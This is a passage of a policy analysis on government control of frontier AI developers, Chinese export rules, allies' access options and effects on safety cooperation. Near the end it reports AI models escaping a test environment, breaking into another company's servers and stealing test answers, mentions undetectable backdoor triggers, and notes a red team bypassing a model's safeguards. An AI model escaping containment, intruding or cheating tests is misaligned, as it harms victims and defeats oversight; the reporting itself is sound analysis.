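A seized model would soon fall behind. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best models a year after a seizure would handle tasks about ten times as long as the seized model could if nobody had improved it. jhallard guesses that such a model would be behind its closed rivals "within a quarter". Consistent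 with that guess, GPT-5.6 had caught up with Anthropic's April model on one cyber test by late June. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best models, so anyone might be able to download a model as capable as the seized one before the courts had settled the compensation.

Falling behind the frontier matters little in an emergency that lasts a few weeks. jhallard also accepts that armed forces often prefer a reliable system to the newest one, and thinks having the newest system matters most in fields such as cyberwarfare. But in a short emergency, a priority order would get the government the same model without a seizure.

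A government that wanted the next model as well would need the staff. Staff mostly stayed in past seizures. When Sawyer took the steel mills in 1952, he asked the companies' presidents to run them for the government. AI researchers can leave more easily than steelworkers could then, because California does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. According to jhallard, many of the most important researchers are rich and care more about their employer's mission than about another million dollars. They also know things that nobody has written down, such as why one training run worked and another failed. The government cannot order them to stay, either. In 1946 Truman asked Congress for the power to draft striking railway workers into the army. The House agreed, but the Senate refused.

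jhallard imagines how a takeover might go wrong. The government forces a developer to retrain its model, and a few senior safety researchers resign over it. Their teams reorganise, which slows everyone else, and investors lose confidence just as the bills for compute fall due. Because the cloud companies would suffer if the developer failed, the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff, more people leave, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

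Some of these steps are more plausible than others. Meta offered researchers tens of millions of dollars each and, by jhallard's account, had still not rejoined the leaders by early 2026, which suggests that a good team is hard to buy. But Anthropic's record listing after its disputes with the government suggests that investors are less nervous than in jhallard's scenario. By then, though, they had seen a court rule for the company and the export controls end within weeks, and a takeover would give them much less reason for hope.

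The staff may also matter less each year. jhallard considers this the main weakness of the argument, because developers are trying to automate their own research. If a developer came to depend on fifteen executives and many AI systems, the government could manage it much like a defence contractor. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts the same eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Planning experiments is only part of a research team's work, but jhallard counted it among the hardest parts to replace. A government that expects this trend to continue has a reason to delay a takeover.

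### The government as a shareholder

President Trump has shown more interest in taking shares in AI companies than in seizing them. On 5 June 2026, he said the government might take stakes in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and called the idea a "partnership" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In an interview published on 1 October, he said he would not nationalize the developers but "might" take shares in them (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

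The Intel stake helps to explain his interest. The government acquired 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and the shares were worth more than $50 billion by the following May (Quartz, 2026). Lichtenberg cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, of about 20 companies in which the administration holds an interest, mostly in minerals, chips and quantum computing. The Miami Herald counted nearly a dozen companies in which the government had invested. The Cato figure is probably higher because it includes warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, and "golden shares", which give a government special powers.

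Here too, the size of the government's stake doesn't determine how much control it has. Its Intel stake came with no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. When U.S. Steel was sold to a Japanese company in 2025, the government received one golden share, which pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving production abroad. A golden share in a frontier developer could give the president a veto over model releases for almost no money.

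OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that developers may want the state as a shareholder to protect them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. Lichtenberg calls state investment in companies like OpenAI "a bailout in a blazer", and reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

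Officials have disagreed about what to do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a national wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children, according to Fortune (2026).

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would go much further. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, that gives the public half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000 annually. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from lists supplied by Congress, would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the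 public. Because the bill calls the transfer a tax, the owners would receive no compensation, though they would surely challenge in court whether a levy on half a company is really a tax. In June the bill had no cosponsors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could still veto it.

A government that owns shares in a developer profits when the developer grows, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. *An End to AI Competition*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns of perverse incentives. A 5% stake in Anthropic at the December price would give the Treasury about $108 billion in a company that the Commerce Department might have to shut off overnight. Governments already face a version of this conflict because they tax the companies they regulate. The conflict would be worse if the government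 owned part of one developer and none of its rival, so Altman's proposal that all of them hand over the same share makes some sense.

### Buying a developer that fails

If an AI company went bankrupt, its price would no longer be an obstacle to nationalizing it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the government wait for a bankruptcy. They think frontier models may never make enough money, because a model loses its value within months and free Chinese models are not far behind.

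One proposal would split a failed developer in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. Local or regional owners would run the data centres as a public utility, much as cities run water systems. Executives and investors would not receive generous payouts, and staff would move to civil service pay.

Courts might well let the government take over an AI company at a low price. After the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008 and took almost 80% of its shares, a large shareholder sued. A judge found in 2015 that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, since the shares would have been worthless if AIG had gone bankrupt. An appeals court later threw out the case because the shareholder had no right to bring it.

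If jhallard is right about the staff, civil service pay is the weak point of the plan. Schneier and Sanders reply that employees who want more can go elsewhere, as long as a private developer can still afford them. Few developers could after a general crash, but Google and Meta have other businesses to pay for their research and would probably hire the best people within weeks. The plan also depends on a failure that looked less likely in December 2026 than when Schneier and Sanders wrote in August, although Anthropic's share price has been too unsteady to rule it out.

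### A single state project

The most ambitious proposals would bring the leading developers together in one government programme. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at every mental task. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project would work, including its security, funding and chain of command.

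The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require officials to plan for a takeover but would not give them the power to carry one out. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that did not comply could not release a model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose options for oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

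MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI, welcomes the clause as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously (*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*). Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (Reason, 2025).

A US president might not need a new law to centralise frontier AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the president could use the allocation power in the Defense Production Act to reserve the necessary chips for one government project. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model, although ownership of the companies would not change. The paper notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

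Supporters of a government project mostly argue that it would improve security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their model weights. But the government can guard a data centre or vet its staff without owning the company, as it does with defence contractors. A single project would also put all the best weights and researchers in one place, which would make theft harder but more rewarding.

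A merger could also end the race between companies. Schneier and Sanders object to the waste of rival training runs and want the public to set the scale of training by weighing costs and benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI study, counts the ability to impose safeguards centrally as an advantage of a national project. jhallard credits the same competition for American developers' lead. Both views can be right. A merger that slows AI down will appeal to someone who thinks it is moving too fast, but not to someone who fears China.

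Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each. They use "lock-in" to mean that harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
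| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, a national project would reduce misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. It would raise the risk of war and lock-in, and it would not help with loss of control, since the government would be racing too. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt, and nobody can measure such risks. Their point about provoking rivals is still hard to dismiss, because Chinese leaders could also read the 2024 commission's description of its programme as "dedicated to racing".

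Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a project would be wise, but suggests ways to make one safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts who could refuse permission for the next model. Staff as well as managers could trigger a pause, and a separate channel would carry their objections to the leadership. She also wants a warning system like the one the United States built in 1959 for urgent intelligence, which cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. These measures would help most if the project's leaders were willing to lose time, but a government that had merged its developers to win a race might not be.

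### Who would hold the power

Supporters of public ownership argue that a few executives should not make decisions that affect everyone. Ackerman objects to a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Senator Sanders complains that a handful of business owners will determine the future of the technology "with no democratic input".

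Opponents answer that a takeover would concentrate power further. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with something like a Chinese social credit system. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, describes such proposals as the latest form of an old demand that political authorities manage each new information technology. Today a user who dislikes one developer's rules can switch to another, and a developer can sue the government, as Anthropic did twice, but neither would be possible if the state owned every developer.

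The accountability argument for public control is therefore strongest when Congress and the courts can check that control, and weakest when the president alone holds it. So far Washington has mostly built presidential control, through informal requests and unpublished rules. Sanders's commission would be an improvement only if a president could not dismiss members who voted against him, and recent Supreme Court rulings have made such dismissals easier.

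## China and the countries without a frontier developer

The US government needs a legal basis to take control of a frontier developer, and the developer can sue. Chinese officials have far more power over private companies and little to fear from the courts, so they have less reason to take a company over. Most other countries have no frontier developer, and their access to the best models depends on what the US and Chinese governments allow.

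### How Beijing can direct a company it does not own

In early 2020 the Chinese government claimed the output of mask factories, some of them foreign-owned, and decided where the masks went, but it left ownership of the factories unchanged. Officials could treat an AI developer in much the same way with powers they already have.

Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the Chinese public, so officials can keep a model off the home market. The Communist Party has branches inside large companies, and the state sometimes buys a small stake that comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

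Officials also influence who gets computing power. According to The Cairo Review, China's current five-year plan calls for the government to buy and lease compute and for a national system to monitor and dispatch it, and state-owned enterprises are under orders to build more. Because China is short of the best chips, whoever allocates the large clusters has a say in which company can train the next model.

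The government also restricts the movement of people and companies. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). New rules in June tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other startups that moved abroad had broken export control laws.

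China's 2010 mobilisation law applies to war or a comparable threat. Once the legislature's standing committee decides to mobilise, local governments can requisition civilian resources if state reserves fall short. Owners must comply, and the state must return the property afterwards or pay compensation. The United States had a similar requisition power until 1953. The Chinese law covers facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, so it applies more clearly to a data centre than to model weights.

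### Steering and seizure

The Cairo Review argues that China steers its AI companies and would seize one only as a last resort. Officials can already get most of what they want, and a takeover could ruin the company. The risk is much the same as in an American takeover, because the leading Chinese developers also rely on paying customers, contact with foreign researchers, some freedom to experiment, and skilled engineers who might leave.

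According to The Cairo Review, five conditions could lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- one company or model becomes indispensable and resists official guidance;
- a model causes a serious cyber, biological or political incident;
- a war, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten China's access to compute;
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's;
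- Chinese developers escape control over compute, for instance by using clusters or investors abroad.

Even then, it expects officials to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and limits on foreign use.

The announcement of Anthropic's Mythos in April was a mild version of the fourth condition. Two of Potkin's sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against China. The commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI startups. They did not take over any of these companies, as The Cairo Review would have predicted. But Mythos did not cause a disaster in China, so this is weak evidence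 about what officials would do after one.

### The October 2026 export draft

Beijing has controlled exports of algorithms for years. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Chinese ministries extended the catalogue to cover technology for recommending content to individual users, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists this technology among the catalogue's AI entries.

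On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Their notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering at once. They must register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of it, and must name the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. The requirement also applies to deals that were already under way.

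The draft treats the various ways of supplying foreigners quite differently, as the ministry's spokesperson explained to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | No export licence needed |
| As published weights | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
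| Installed on other servers abroad | Licence needed |

Technology that is already public is exempt. The strictest rules concern training data and sensitive uses. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan 2026) summarises a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. According to the post, China would ban exports of any model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law. The post also lists three thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. As AI improves, ordinary models will pass the first two thresholds, but the third will always apply to China's best models.

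The Chinese draft is nearly the reverse of the American directive of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using two models on American servers. The draft controls the transfer of the technology itself, which is also what American export law covers most clearly, and does not restrict foreigners' use of models on Chinese servers. A foreign customer of a Chinese chatbot would therefore not lose access under the draft, but officials could still privately order the company to cut the customer off.

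The ministry's spokesperson justified the draft by saying that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft would ban exports of that technology and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. Rivalry with the United States surely matters too, but the draft shows little sign that officials are trying to prevent a shortage. It would even make it easier for Chinese companies to have chips made abroad. Earlier in the year, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* had reported that officials were asking whether to forbid foreign factories from making chips to Chinese designs.

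### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

A month after the draft, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and did not publish the weights. Earlier Qwen flagships had been open, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan 2026). The model is above the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters, but that alone does not show that Beijing kept it closed.

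The evidence suggests that money is the more likely reason Alibaba withheld the weights. Under the draft, it could have published them with an automatic licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed their registration within a week and received the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Alibaba had also kept two Qwen models closed earlier in 2026, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, a post by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. The post points out that the best models now cost billions to develop and that companies struggle to earn that back if they give them away.

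A stricter policy is still possible. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. Potkin notes that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposal. Officials now also learn about a release through registration before it happens, which gives them time to stop it.

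### What other governments did after June 2026

After the American directive, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Leaders raised the matter on the sidelines of the G7 summit that month, and Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of countries with assured access to future models.

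Australia had already waited two months for the preview version of Mythos. Its defence minister, Richard Marles, called the American controls "teething problems" but told a defence conference that the country should "build some agency" in AI. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, took this as a reason to negotiate with Washington, because Australia has few advantages in developing a frontier model.

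Japan had received favourable treatment before the directive. The US treasury secretary reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. *Against Comparative Advantage* takes this as evidence that Washington was already using access as a tool of foreign policy.

The large national AI programmes mostly predate the directive. The EU announced a €200 billion investment plan in 2025 that includes four or five data centres with about 100,000 chips each. Japan is paying for a few domestic models as a fallback. In 2025, South Korea chose five domestic teams to compete to build a national model. India has concentrated on Indian-language models such as Sarvam, which it uses in health and education. So the directive seems to have affected allied governments' requests to Washington more than their own AI programmes.

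These governments have five main options, each with a rough counterpart in the pandemic. The cost figures are from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Option | Likely cost | Who could still cut off access | Pandemic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to American models | Political concessions | Washington | Advance purchase agreements |
| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Washington, if the model is American and closed | Licensed local production |
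| Chinese open-weight models | The compute to run them | Beijing, for future models only | Chinese vaccines |
| A domestic frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | Whoever supplies the chips | A home-grown vaccine |
| Threats to withhold chipmaking equipment | Lost sales and American countermeasures | Washington, if it does not give in | Britain's lipids |

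### Guaranteed access

The United States Studies Centre wants trusted allies to get priority access to the strongest models. It suggests that Washington could instead reserve those models for security agencies and vetted organisations in allied countries. Ito (2026), a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the AI company Sakana AI, also puts access first in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, and argues that resilient allies make the United States stronger.

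A guarantee costs little money, but the United States may want something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a partnership that includes a huge data-centre campus.

Vaccine contracts gave buyers a place in the queue but did not protect them when the seller fell short. After AstraZeneca missed its deliveries to the EU, a Brussels court ordered it in June 2021 to supply another 50 million doses by late September, when the worst of the shortage was over. A promise of AI access from the American government would be worth more than one from a developer, because the government is more likely to cut off access. But no foreign court could enforce it in time, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that such assurances can ever be fully credible. Europe built its own navigation satellites even though the United States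 was an ally and had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000.

Ito also recommends that organisations use several models and switch between them, so that losing one matters less. This works well if one developer fails or raises its prices, but less well against the US government, which could restrict all the American models at once and leave only weaker ones to switch to.

### Running models at home

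A government can buy or rent chips in its own country and use them to run models for ministries, hospitals and power companies. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this realistic even for states that start with almost nothing. Running models costs much less than training them. Much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to repair first, also does not need the best model.

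A country with the chips on its own soil can still lose access to a model, because the US government can order an American company that owns the weights to stop serving it. The host government could seize the data centre, but the company might delete the weights first. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner and that four fifths of those partners are American. It concluded that national data centres mostly move a country's dependence from one American supplier to another.

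Local production can make up for a blocked import, as it did in Australia. When Italy blocked a shipment of AstraZeneca's vaccine to Australia in March 2021, the Australian company CSL was about to start delivering the same vaccine from its Melbourne plant, under an order for about 50 million doses, so the loss hardly mattered. In April, though, the Australian government advised people under 50 to take Pfizer's vaccine instead, because AstraZeneca's had been linked to rare blood clots, and Pfizer's had to be imported. An AI model that a country can run at home may likewise turn out to be its second choice.

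African countries got local production too late. The South African company Aspen got a licence to make and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand in March 2022, but nobody placed an order, because the world already had enough doses. Data centres are a better investment in this respect, since a country can use them every day before an emergency.

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models, so a country that wants a fallback outside the US government's control will probably choose one of them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights and enough compute to run them, because downloaded weights keep working even if the download site closes.

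Countries cut off from American models could fall back on Chinese ones, but these are weaker at cyber operations, where a cut-off would hurt most. In a British and American test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

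*Against Comparative Advantage* also objects that governments need the best models most in defence and intelligence, where trusting a Chinese one is riskiest. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger, and researchers have no reliable way to find such a backdoor. Running the model on domestic servers keeps the data in the country but does not remove a backdoor.

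Many countries made the same compromise with vaccines. China exported well over a billion doses in 2021, often to countries still waiting for Western ones. The Chinese vaccines prevented fewer infections than Pfizer's, but Sinovac's was about 86% effective at preventing death in Chile. A second-best vaccine was far better than none, and the same is probably true of AI models. But just as vaccinated people needed boosters, a country with an ageing model will need a new one, so it still depends on Beijing.

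Like RUSI, The Cairo Review expects American restrictions to make Chinese models more attractive, because users value access that Washington cannot interrupt. This is plausible, but the best-known download figures predate the directive. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American ones at just under 16%. Potkin attributes the spread of Chinese models to low costs and improving capability. Some customers would have switched without any American restriction, so the share that left because of the directive is unknown.

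American officials were also considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, according to reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the government to preserve American developers' access to these models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. If the US government also restricted which Chinese models its allies may use, those allies could lose both the American models and their Chinese substitutes.

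### Building a frontier model

A determined government can afford to match an old model much more easily than a current one. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, while better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At these rates, if the best model costs $1 billion to train today, a country could match it in two years for about $125 million, but a new frontier model would then cost about $5.8 billion.

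The EU faces obstacles besides money. Each of its planned large data centres would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2, an American cluster of about 550,000. The chips come from abroad, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

*Against Comparative Advantage* defends national models with the example of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country to put less emphasis on steel because it had no iron ore and little capital. By 1981 the bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient producer. The post does not expect middle powers to match American developers. It argues that they should build better open models as a fallback that nobody can switch off, which would also give them more leverage in negotiations with Washington. That aim is easier to defend than parity, but the comparison with steel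 is imperfect because a mill stays useful for decades, while a model needs replacing within a year or so.

Countries that tried to develop their own vaccines had mixed results. Cuba succeeded and had vaccinated most of its people by the end of 2021. Australia abandoned a promising candidate in December 2020 because it caused false positive results in HIV tests, but it had also ordered vaccines from abroad. A government that puts most of its AI budget into one national model would have no such backup if the model performed poorly.

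### Threats to withhold chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands could in theory answer an American cut-off by stopping exports of ASML's machines. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that such a threat works only if the country can withstand American retaliation, both in the same dispute and in other areas, such as trade or defence. Few allies could, and ASML itself depends on American parts, including the light sources that its California subsidiary makes.

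The closest parallel from the pandemic is Britain's supply of lipids to Pfizer. Britain and the EU could each have hurt the other within weeks, but a halt to exports of chipmaking machines would take effect far too slowly to match an American cut-off.

The Netherlands has already faced rapid retaliation in another dispute. On 30 September 2025 its government used a 1952 law on scarce goods to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, without taking ownership. Within days, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. The case shows that a European government can quickly take control of a technology company, but that a larger power can make it back down.

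### The EU's emergency powers

After the pandemic and the chip shortage that accompanied it, the EU gave itself two powers that resemble American priority orders.

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since May 2026. If member states declare an emergency, the European Commission can ask companies in the EU to prioritize orders for crisis goods. A company may refuse, but once it accepts, those orders take precedence over its other contracts. The law also limits how far member states can block trade with one another, as several did with masks in 2020.

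This power could help hospitals get servers or cooling equipment, but it would not give them access to a model, because priority requests are for goods and developers sell model access as a service. The act also excludes semiconductors, which the EU regulates separately.

Under the European Chips Act of 2023, the Commission can require certain factories to fill orders for critical sectors first during a declared chip crisis. This power applies mainly to plants with a special status under the act and to companies that accepted the duty in return for public money. But European factories mostly make chips for cars and industrial machines, not the advanced chips that AI needs, so an order could keep a hospital's equipment working but could not add much AI capacity.

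National governments may have stronger powers. France's defence code lets the government requisition companies, goods and services when needed to counter a threat to the nation. This power could cover Mistral, the leading French AI developer, and data centres on French soil, but not the weights of an American model stored on servers in Virginia.

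## How commandeering and hoarding affect cooperation on AI safety

A government that withholds a model in a crisis may still need other countries' help to keep that model safe. A weakness found in one country exists wherever people use the model, and an AI agent that escapes from a test can break into computers anywhere. Safety cooperation means sharing test results, incident reports or safety research across borders, or making joint commitments on dangerous AI. Hoarding can damage this cooperation, and so can commandeering, which means forcing a company to serve the state first.

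### When a country expects nothing in return

Since 1952, national laboratories have sent influenza samples free of charge to centres that work with the World Health Organization (WHO). The centres track how the virus changes and pass suitable strains to vaccine companies. By the end of 2006, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, then learned that the Australian company CSL had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. She expected rich countries to buy all of the vaccine in a pandemic, and Indonesia stopped sending samples.

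The WHO and Indonesia announced a settlement in March 2007, but few samples arrived over the next few years. The WHO's centres therefore knew less about whether the virus was becoming more dangerous in the country where it was killing the most people. Indonesia's refusal did lead to a better deal. In 2011 WHO members agreed that companies using the network's influenza samples must give something back, and the large vaccine makers have mostly promised the WHO about a tenth of their output in a pandemic. That agreement covers only influenza, so it did nothing for poorer countries during COVID-19.

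Countries without a frontier developer also have safety information worth sharing, such as records of attacks on their hospitals or a way around a model's safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Xander Davies, head of red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had bypassed some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within a few hours of getting access. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that after two more days the method sometimes worked for multi-step malicious tasks. Three days after Davies's post, the United States cut off all foreign users of the model, though it is unclear whether the post influenced the decision.

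Unlike Indonesia, which stopped sharing its virus samples, Britain kept telling Americans what it found. Within six weeks it was testing another model jointly with the US government. Britain had a good reason to keep sharing, because its findings make developers willing to give the institute access. It also had less leverage than Indonesia, because American testers can look for the same flaws themselves, while nobody else had the Indonesian samples. A country is more likely to respond as Indonesia did if it has suffered an unusual attack and has no early access to lose.

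### When a country is punished for reporting

On 25 November 2021 South African scientists announced that they had found a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the next day, and the EU and the United States followed within days. Omicron had already reached the Netherlands by then, where laboratories later found it in a sample from 19 November. The American ban lasted until 31 December, although the variant was spreading quickly inside the United States long before that. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to a punishment for being good at detecting variants. South African scientists warned that without flights they would run out of the chemicals they needed to track the virus.

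Under international health rules, governments must report such an event within 24 hours of assessing it, and other governments must not restrict travel more than necessary. Nobody enforces either duty. A country that did less sequencing would not have faced a travel ban in November 2021, though it might have later. Scientists can also be punished at home. In January 2020 the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the first public genome of the coronavirus, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

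AI developers got a similar lesson from the June 2026 directive. A trusted partner had reportedly told officials about a weakness in Fable 5, which led to a worldwide shutdown of two models rather than just a demand to repair one. A company that finds a weakness in its own model could conclude that fixing it quietly is safer.

The companies have nevertheless kept disclosing serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), the models stole the answers to the test they were taking. Meta and Anthropic later admitted that their AI systems had also broken into other organisations. These disclosures offer limited reassurance, because in each case a victim might have noticed the break-in. If an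 agent escapes onto its developer's own network and staff stop it there, people outside the company might never find out.

A foreign government has another reason not to report an AI incident. If it reports that an American model helped attackers shut down its power grid, the US government may cut off foreign access to the model, including for the grid operators who were using it to find the remaining flaws. South Africa lost flights and tourists when it reported Omicron, but it kept its means of fighting the virus, apart from some laboratory supplies.

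### Cutting off foreign researchers and testers

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14. One of those who left, in July 2019, was an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency and trained Chinese disease investigators. The CDC denied that her departure delayed news of the outbreak. That is impossible to check, but a government has fewer ways to learn of trouble abroad when its experts no longer work there.

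The June directive had no exception for safety researchers or for testers employed by allied governments, so it covered the British institute's staff as well as the foreign engineers whom Anthropic had to lock out. It is unclear whether the British testers lost access in those weeks, since government testers may access models by a different route than customers do.

The British institute's clearest exclusion came on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only and, for the first time, did not let the institute test a new model beforehand. Similar American organisations did get access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week or so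 earlier.

The reason emerged on 24 September. The White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with the GPT-6 Astra test, unless American officials had already finished their own test of the model.

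On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He had lobbied for it (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain is about as well placed as any country, being a close ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, yet it still had to negotiate at ministerial level to regain access that developers had been giving it voluntarily.

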